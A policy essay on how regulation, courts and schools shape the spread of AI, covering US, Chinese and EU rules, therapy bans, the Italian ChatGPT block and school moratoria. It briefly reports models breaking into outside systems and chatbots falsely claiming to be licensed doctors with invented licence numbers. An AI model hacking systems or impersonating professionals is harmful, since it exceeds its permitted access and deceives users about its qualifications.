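Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that the executive order does not define when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. The article proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. This limit would matter most to small developers, which can't afford to hold back a finished product indefinitely and have less influence in Washington than OpenAI.

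After a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside systems, Trump turned to a broader agreement on safety. On 29 September he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

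- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep it from breaking into systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent board members** that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company deals with them.

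The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord raises the possibility of future laws but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Under the accord, nobody outside a company can stop a release. An auditor can report that the controls are failing but can't hold the model back. A company's board can usually overrule its executives, but it could do that before the accord, which sets no penalty for a board that ignores a bad audit. The accord may still make a release harder to defend if an auditor's warning against releasing the model becomes public.

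### The request to pause cryptography research

Officials can also use the accord to pressure companies. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank accounts and private messages. The administration asked them to pause this work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). One fear was that China would steal the results and use them to break encryption. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a summary on the news site Digg.

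The request became public in early December, in a week of confusing announcements. On 2 December the NSA, citing private disclosures from AI companies, urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

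Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret and were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

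The companies therefore accepted secrecy and limits on what their models will do, but publicly defended continuing the research. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. On the day of the joint statement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was critical that the companies act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the White House accord. He thus treated a voluntary accord as a standard the government could hold them to.

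VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he names none besides those already public. The executive order gives officials no power to reject a model, so if the report is accurate, developers either agreed or feared an order like the one in June. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders have little way to settle the disagreement because an informal request may leave no public record.

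Informal requests suit an emergency in which publishing the reason would help attackers, but they are much less suitable for routine release decisions. A developer that agrees to wait has no deadline it can cite, and its customers may never learn why the product is late.

### China's filing system and draft export rules

China has a standing system for every company offering generative AI to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most chatbots. A provincial office checks the documents first, then the national regulator decides. Companies that use AI only internally or for research are exempt.

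The process is called filing, but it works much like a licence because a provider normally waits for the regulator to accept its documents before launching. The technical standard behind the rules requires the provider to inspect at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. At least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 or more test questions must also be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, such as requests for material that incites people to overthrow the state, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

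The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Products that only build on an accepted model go through a simpler registration with a provincial office. The totals suggest that the system does little to limit the number of AI products available in China. But they leave out rejected applications and waiting times, so they can't show how much the system delays each product.

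The first launches give some idea of the delay. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of services won approval. It waited five and a half months partly because the government did not finish the rules until July, whereas later providers knew the tests in advance.

The main difference between China's filing system and the American review is that American officials test whether a model can hack, while the Chinese tests concentrate on what a service tells the public. A model that is excellent at hacking could pass the Chinese tests if its answers were acceptable, and a company could use it internally without filing. However, the Chinese system is more predictable because a company knows most of the tests before it applies.

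In October 2026 China also proposed controls on sending AI abroad. The draft lists 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The US Commerce Department treated that kind of remote use as an export in June.

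The draft matters for how AI spreads outside China because Chinese open-weight models are the main substitutes for American models that developers withhold. It exempts technology that developers have already published and promises simpler licensing for new open-source exports. If officials grant those licences quickly, substitutes will keep arriving at about the same pace. If they refuse licences for models with strong hacking abilities, American developers could delay the spread of those abilities for longer by withholding their own models. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk notes in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

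### What the European Union requires before sale

The European Union does not approve general-purpose models before they go on sale. Its AI Act instead imposes duties on developers and lets the European Commission act against those that break them. Since August 2025, a developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to:

- keep technical documents ready for regulators;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
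- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. CGTN contrasted these binding duties with Trump's voluntary framework.

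A developer can do much of this while preparing a launch, so the Act need not add a fixed delay. Many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, they normally send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on a risky model by the time they put it on the market, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

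The AI Office got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

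The EU's system goes beyond paperwork because it includes the power to withdraw a model. But it is likely to work more slowly than Lutnick's letter, because the Commission has to justify its demands and a developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. A withdrawal would also apply only in the EU.

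## Laws that limit where and how AI may be used

A government can leave a model on sale and regulate what people do with it. For example, a law can forbid a company from selling AI therapy but let it use the same model to write advertisements. Such laws can also cover older AI that isn't affected by decisions about releasing new models, such as the simple statistical software that helps judges decide on bail.

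### How a law on use slows or speeds adoption

A ban rules out some users or uses, which lowers M, the eventual number of adopters in the Bass model. Its effect depends on how well the authorities enforce it. People may still get the same help from a foreign supplier, or from a general chatbot that isn't sold for the banned purpose.

Duties to test, document and monitor an AI system raise its cost. Much of that cost is fixed regardless of how often a firm uses the system, so these duties discourage small firms most. Suppose compliance costs an employer €50,000 a year and a tool for screening job applications saves €5 on each one. The tool is worth buying only if the employer gets more than 10,000 applications a year. If the seller can do the compliance work once for 500 customers, each customer's share is €100 and the tool pays for itself after 20 applications. Duties on sellers therefore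 slow adoption much less than duties on every user, although they favour sellers who already have many customers.

A law that requires human review limits how much time AI can save. If a clerk takes ten minutes to assess an insurance claim and four minutes to check an AI's assessment, the law reduces the saving from ten minutes to six. If the clerk instead approves every assessment after ten seconds, most of the saving returns, but the review no longer provides the protection the law intended.

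Uncertainty about what is legal can delay uses that legislators never meant to restrict. A firm has good reason to wait if a mistake would be expensive and regulators have promised guidance soon. A clear law can therefore speed adoption. In 2000, for example, the US Congress stopped courts from rejecting a contract merely because the parties had signed it electronically. Rules that require someone to check a product can also increase demand if the check makes people trust the product more.

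### The EU's bans and its postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models appear above, also regulates uses. It bans a few, imposes heavy duties on others that it calls high-risk, requires some systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and leaves most uses alone. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
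- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm;
- "social scoring", which means treating people badly because of unrelated or trivial behaviour;
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality;
- building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
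- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the regulation, a seller breaks the law if it intends a system to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result and the seller has not taken reasonable precautions. A general image generator with good safeguards can therefore stay on sale. Companies that break the bans in the Act risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

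A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as some medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Systems that do only a narrow preparatory task in these areas can be exempt, provided they don't profile people.

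The seller of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documents, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. The buyer will have duties too. An employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants, for example, will have to put a competent person in charge of overseeing the system, keep its records and tell the people it affects.

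These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first deadline it changed.

| Rule | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |
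| Marking of AI-generated content, for certain systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties in the eight listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act's requirements are general, and a company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it has met them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still writing the rest. The amending regulation also cites slow preparations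 by national governments and states that the burden on companies was heavier than the EU had expected.

The EU loosened some of the rules as well. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, so fewer products will be classed as high-risk. The law professor Raposo (2026) nevertheless calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

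The postponement probably speeds adoption a little in the meantime, because a bank can install credit-scoring software in 2026 without paying for compliance. But the bank still doesn't know exactly what it will have to do in December 2027, so a cautious one may keep waiting. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because it lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their designs later change significantly.

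### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 1 August 2025, is much narrower than the EU's law. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law's stated aims are to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of the state's therapists, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

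Licensed therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills, keep notes and look for trends in anonymised records, as long as they take full responsibility. Before a therapist uses AI with recorded or transcribed sessions, the client must receive a written explanation and agree to it. Ticking a box under general terms of use doesn't count. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

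The law could stop one kind of adoption while speeding another, because it settles whether therapists may legally use software to write up their notes.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not specify how to count violations. A company whose app illegally treats 1,000 people in Illinois could owe $10 million if each person counts as one violation, but at most $10,000 if offering the app counts as a single violation, which a large company could treat as a business expense.

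The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. The first two exemptions offer little to a chatbot company because their definitions require a religious leader or someone with personal experience of mental illness or addiction. The self-help exemption is more useful because a company can remove the word "therapy" from its advertising and sell much the same product as a wellness guide.

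General chatbots are a larger gap. The Act defines therapy as a service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. A company that never presents its chatbot as a therapist can argue that it offers no such service, although the definition could cover a chatbot that comforts lonely people. The law also sets no penalty for people who ask a chatbot for comfort. It may therefore push people from specialised apps, some of which have clinical advisers, towards general chatbots that don't.

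No penalty under the Act has been widely reported, but the Act has still affected some companies. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing as their makers waited for the law to become clearer. The maker of one app, Ash, told people in Illinois to complain to their legislators.

Six other states have similar bans. Nevada's became law shortly before Illinois's, and the others are in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). In California, State Senator Steve Padilla proposed a bill that would set nearly the same limits as the Illinois law, letting AI help clinicians and do paperwork but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set Some Limits*).

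In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, because a chatbot there had claimed to be a licensed doctor. A month later a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five sites other than Character.AI gave the reporter false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). The reporter sometimes had to create the doctor character first, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users meet one. But it does show that the lawsuit had not yet led every competitor to fix the problem.

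### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

The effect of a law such as the AI Act on adoption is hard to measure, because companies prepare for it at different times while many other things change. A sudden block is easier to study. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data in ChatGPT, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models. People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT around 1 April and regained it four weeks later, after OpenAI addressed the authority's concerns.

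Economists used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy, where ChatGPT was blocked, with programmers in nearby countries who still had it. If the two groups' work had been changing in the same way before the block, the block probably caused any difference that appeared afterward.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied 8,193 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. For two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a finished version of their software. The effect then disappeared. Only about 2.4% of these programmers published a finished version on a typical day, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

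Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this draft a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the block. They found no significant effect on overall output. Programmers with newer accounts, whom they treated as less experienced, became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

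Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise. The finding on the quality of beginners' work held up after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the finding on its quantity became weaker.

A longer study by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week block, during it, and for four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more. Beginners' output depended most on ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found.

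The studies covered different periods, which explains part of their disagreement. Software projects take weeks, so four days may be too short to show what programmers lose without a tool, although a longer period leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the results. Bonabi and colleagues' study is the better guide to how much a lasting block would reduce output. The 6.4% fall it found is an average over all the programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them had been using it, those users' output would have fallen by about 19%.

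Many Italians looked for ways around the block. The easiest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google's index of VPN searches, which has a maximum of 100, was 52 points higher in Italy than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without the block. It averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9%.

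These figures show that people tried to evade the block but not how many succeeded. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid VPNs on their computers. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that relied on OpenAI's technology. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing one product, partly offset by evasion and substitutes, rather than the effect of losing access to AI altogether.

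Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT is an uncertain guide to the effects of a similar block in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old then, and few firms had built their work around it. Users now have many more substitutes, including open-weight models, so more of them would probably switch if one product were blocked. But anybody who relied on that product and couldn't switch would lose much more than a programmer did in 2023.

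### Whether election laws reduce the use of AI

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 American states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated material in elections or require campaigns to label it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) tested whether candidates in those states used less AI. The study collected websites, emails and posts on X for 12,977 candidates in elections from 2023 to 2025. Detection software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated.

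Candidates covered by such a law did not use measurably less AI overall. Candidates for federal office used slightly less, but candidates for state and local office showed no clear difference. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that even the federal result doesn't prove that the laws changed behaviour. In a separate analysis that controlled for party, funding and other features, candidates in states with a ban had about 15% more AI-generated content than those in states with no law. This may only be because states are more likely to pass laws when their campaigns already use a lot of AI.

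This is weak evidence that laws restricting AI use don't work, because these laws cover so little. Nearly all of them concern "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the 30 to 120 days before an election. A candidate who asks a chatbot to write an honest page about school funding breaks none of them. The study also left out video, where the most harmful fakes may appear.

The study does show that labelling rules are hard to enforce. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only one campaign website that said AI had generated its content. Election boards often lack the means to detect AI, and candidates have a reason not to disclose their use of it, because voters trusted candidates less when they saw a label in an experiment the study cites. If labels were common, that distrust might reduce the use of AI in campaigns more than the threat of a fine does.

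### Who can override a state's AI law

American states can regulate most activities within their borders, including professions, insurance and employment. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called pre-emption. A president can't override them alone, but can put conditions on some federal money, press Congress to act and direct the Justice Department to sue states.

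In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, objected that the bill would remove the states' protections without replacing them with federal ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, but many of the same senators might accept pre-emption of state laws as part of a federal law with its own rules.

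President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, after an attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill failed. The order created a group in the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave states free to protect children, decide on data centres and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

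An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Illinois's ban on AI therapy stayed in force. The order works by making state laws riskier to pass. A poor state that depends on broadband grants has more reason to hesitate than California does. The order also creates uncertainty for companies, which may have to prepare for a state law that a court could later strike down.

In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge ahead*, Levy (2026) reported in June that some states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning six months earlier. The number of states that ban AI therapy has grown from two to seven since 2025. Some members of Congress also want to add rules. In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown proposed a national requirement to label AI-altered video and audio of candidates, as Gueorguieva and colleagues note.

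Pre-emption would speed adoption most where a state ban is the only obstacle. It would make less difference in a hospital that distrusts a product or can't afford it. Pre-emption would also end the effect that state laws can have on people elsewhere, because a company may find it cheaper to follow California's rules everywhere than to sell two versions of its product.

### Courts as a brake

Courts can remove limits on AI as well as impose them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on AI-generated election material. The judge ruled that one violated the right to free speech and that the other conflicted with a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

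On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, a much broader limit than any of these laws sets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on AI's danger to humanity.

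This route is attractive because it needs no new law. A judge who thinks the danger is urgent can order a temporary halt long before a trial. But California generally requires private plaintiffs in such cases to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm is a possible future catastrophe. A judge may also decide that a question this large belongs to Congress. The companies' leaders have said that AI could be catastrophic, but they have also said that they can build it safely, so quoting them doesn't prove that their business is unfair.

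Even a victory would affect the spread of AI slowly, because existing models would stay on sale. The order would bind only the five companies, so developers elsewhere, including Chinese developers of open-weight models, could continue. Judging by Gan's model, they would progress more slowly because they could no longer learn from the leaders' advances.

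## Schools, universities and AI training

A school board can keep AI out of its classrooms without waiting for a legislature or a court. Schools and universities affect the spread of AI by allowing or forbidding it in lessons and assignments, teaching people the skills to use it, and shaping their judgement of when not to. These effects can conflict. For example, pupils who learn that chatbots invent sources may use them more skilfully but less often.

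### Who decides

| Who | What they can decide | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| National ministry | The curriculum, official textbooks and national guidance | Schools may be free to ignore guidance |
| State or region | Conditions such as parental consent, and some funding | Districts and schools have to enforce the conditions |
| District or municipality | What pupils can reach on school devices and accounts | Pupils have their own phones and computers |
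| Head teacher | School rules, staff training and small purchases | The district often controls contracts and budgets |
| Teacher | Whether a lesson or assignment allows AI | Nobody supervises homework |
| Parent | Consent, and use at home | Other software increasingly includes AI |
| Examiner | Whether AI may help with work that counts towards a grade | Candidates do coursework out of sight |

News reports sometimes say a government has banned something when it has only recommended a ban. In June 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced new standards for generative AI in schools. From late August, pupils aged 6 to 13 should as a rule not use it, and those aged 14 to 16 can use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision (Solsvik, 2026, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school*). Older students should learn to use it well, to prepare for work and further study.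 Støre fears that young children who use AI will skip important steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics.

But NTB's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, from the Norwegian news agency, describes these standards as national recommendations, with exceptions for pupils who need AI tools. In 2024 Udir, the education directorate, had told the bodies that run schools, mostly municipalities, to decide for themselves whether to offer pupils AI. The education minister still relies on persuasion. In August she asked municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in schools, according to NTB's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026). In Denmark the decision is even more local, because each school's board approves its teaching resources, according to Eurydice, a European network that describes education systems.

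The EU's AI Act leaves most decisions about AI in schools to national governments. It regulates AI that schools use on pupils, such as grading software, but not AI that pupils use themselves (Stan, 2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*).

When parents decide, the result depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing. In September 2026, Florida's Board of Education ruled that parents must opt in before their children use AI teaching tools directly (Saunders, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, 2026). California took the opposite approach to school laptops, which families can now opt out of (Associated Press, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). Suppose 10% of parents object to an AI tool and another 30% never answer the school's letters. Then 60% of pupils can use the tool under an opt-in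 rule, compared with 90% under an opt-out rule.

Examiners can reduce the use of AI, without restricting classroom devices, by basing grades on supervised exams instead of essays written at home. Pupils gain by letting a chatbot write a graded essay, but if they let it do their homework, they may do worse in a supervised exam. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several Chinese AI companies switched off their chatbots' ability to read photographs, so that candidates couldn't get answers by photographing the questions. This worked only because the companies cooperated, and it lasted a few days.

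### How AI entered American schools

Most American schools began using AI before anyone in charge decided they should. For *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 school principals between December 2025 and February 2026 and asked whether teachers at their school had been using generative AI by June of each year since 2022. The share answering yes rose from 6% for 2022 to about 20% for 2023 and 90% for 2025.

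Those figures are the share of schools where some teachers used AI, not the share of teachers who did. *Addressing the Reality Gap* (Fournier and Łodzikowski, 2026) cites a separate Gallup survey, which found that 60% of teachers used AI for work in the 2024–25 school year. The principals were also relying on memory. A few generative tools were available in June 2022, but ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so some of the 6% had probably confused their dates.

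Only 1.7% of the principals that Campos and Singleton contacted took part. To check whether those who answered were unusual, the economists offered money to randomly chosen principals. The offers raised the response rate, and the differences between types of school stayed about the same. But fewer than 2% responded even in the groups offered the most, so the check can't rule out that principals interested in AI were more likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that AI spread quickly through schools, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 90%.

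Little of schools' use of AI came from central direction. In Campos and Singleton's survey, 58% of principals had no written policy on generative AI, and 76% of schools had no licence for an AI tutoring product. Nearly half the schools encouraged pupils to use AI within rules, and almost as many discouraged it without banning it. Teachers mostly used ChatGPT, for paperwork and lesson plans. By June 2025 staff at about 64% of schools had received some training, so in many schools staff used AI before they were trained.

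Teachers' private use of AI is hard to slow from above because there is no central programme to cancel. A freeze on software purchases would miss most of it, because a teacher can open a free chatbot in a browser. A written ban would have to change the habits of teachers who already find AI useful, and it would be hard to enforce because principals rarely see teachers planning lessons at home. A government would have more effect on the products that schools buy, or on the chatbot companies, than on teachers' private use.

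Orbach makes a seemingly opposite argument, that fragmented control slows the adoption of AI in American schools. The United States has more than 13,000 school districts, and the federal government provides only about 8% of public-school funding. A district that rebuilds its lessons around AI on its own finds few ready-made products and risks teaching a curriculum that other schools, universities and employers don't recognise. Once enough districts adopt AI, companies make products for them and standards change, as happened with the internet in the 1990s. Orbach therefore wants a flexible national standard for AI in schools, with federal grants for those that follow it.

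Both accounts can be right. Teachers can try a chatbot without permission, so fragmentation does little to slow casual use and makes it hard to stop. Redesigning lessons takes money, training and agreement, all of which take longer to arrange in a fragmented system. Campos and Singleton's data fit this explanation. Their index of how far each school had integrated AI covers policies, training, tutoring products and plans as well as use. Private and charter schools, which have more freedom than ordinary public schools, scored lower. Schools with poorer pupils also scored lower, and differences in district size accounted for about 36% of that gap. Large districts can write one policy and negotiate one contract for hundreds of schools.

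The obstacles that principals reported, such as cost and teachers' lack of skill, did not predict how far a school had integrated AI. The best predictor was the principal's belief that AI improves learning, though principals may believe this because their schools use AI. If belief drives integration, a sceptical principal could slow it more than a tight budget would.

### New York's two bans

New York City first restricted AI in its schools in January 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, a month after Los Angeles did. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that by May New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to embrace the chatbot, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. The bans were too brief, and too easy to evade on a phone, to show what keeping AI out of schools would do.

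The city's second attempt began in March 2026 with draft guidelines that left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft had "missed the mark", and the city paused software purchases over the summer. On 2 September it announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI from pre-school to eighth grade, when they are about 13. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

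The city has different rules for high-school students, up to 50,000 of whom can take part in five trials of AI tools, mostly for short periods. Students can use one tool, for close reading, for 15 minutes a week, or about nine hours over a school year. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says every high-school student must also take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its risks and its appropriate uses. Pupils with disabilities keep the assistive technology they need. Teachers can use approved AI tools to plan lessons but not to grade work or decide whether a pupil moves up a year.

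On the same day, the Los Angeles school district announced a stricter rule, a one-year halt to generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that software was already blocking the tools, which surprised parents and the school board. A district can act this quickly because it controls the devices.

A school district has little control over AI use beyond its own classrooms and devices. *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* (Ross, 2026) notes that pupils can still use chatbots on their own devices and accounts. American pupils spend only about a fifth of their waking hours in school, and principals in Campos and Singleton's survey thought homework help was the most common use. Los Angeles can restrict AI use for homework on school laptops, but not on pupils' phones. Even on school devices,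 Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, thinks that switching off generative AI across a whole district may be impossible because so much other software now includes it.

The two moratoria cover about 2% of American public-school pupils. Their wider effect depends on whether other districts copy them, and *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reports that some education-technology experts fear they will. Orbach's argument about critical mass also applies in reverse, since companies have less reason to make AI products for young children if the two largest districts won't buy them. *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026) reports that some candidates for the board pledged to push for a three-year ban that would also apply to teachers.

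These restrictions will probably be harder to reverse than the bans of 2023. Groups of parents and teachers campaigned for them, and Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if officials back down. Campaigners in New York had wanted two years of restrictions, according to Fortune (2026).

New York may learn little about whether its moratorium helped. A panel of teachers, parents, officials and experts will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027, before the school year ends. The moratorium covers every younger pupil in the city's public schools at once, so the panel has no similar local pupils to compare them with. Many of the pupils covered will also have used AI at home. Delaying AI in randomly chosen schools would have given clearer results, though parents might have resented the random selection.

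### National programmes in South Korea, China and Estonia

South Korea tried to speed adoption by making AI part of its official textbooks. Its education ministry planned to require, from March 2025, digital textbooks that adapt exercises to each pupil, starting with mathematics, English and computing in four grades. After many parents and teachers objected, the ministry let schools choose whether to use them in the first year. About a third of schools adopted them that spring. Nearly all schools in the city of Daegu did, compared with fewer than a tenth in Sejong, so regional education offices evidently had a large influence.

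In August 2025, after a change of president, South Korea's National Assembly reclassified the AI textbooks as supplementary material. Schools could still use them, but the ministry could no longer require it, and schools that wanted them had a weaker claim on public money. By the autumn, about half as many schools were using them as in the spring. Teachers had also complained of technical faults and extra work, so the change of status was not the only cause. South Korea had spent about 1.2 trillion won (roughly $850 million) on the programme. A ministry can bring AI into schools quickly by requiring it, but teachers who never wanted it may stop using it just as quickly once the requirement ends.

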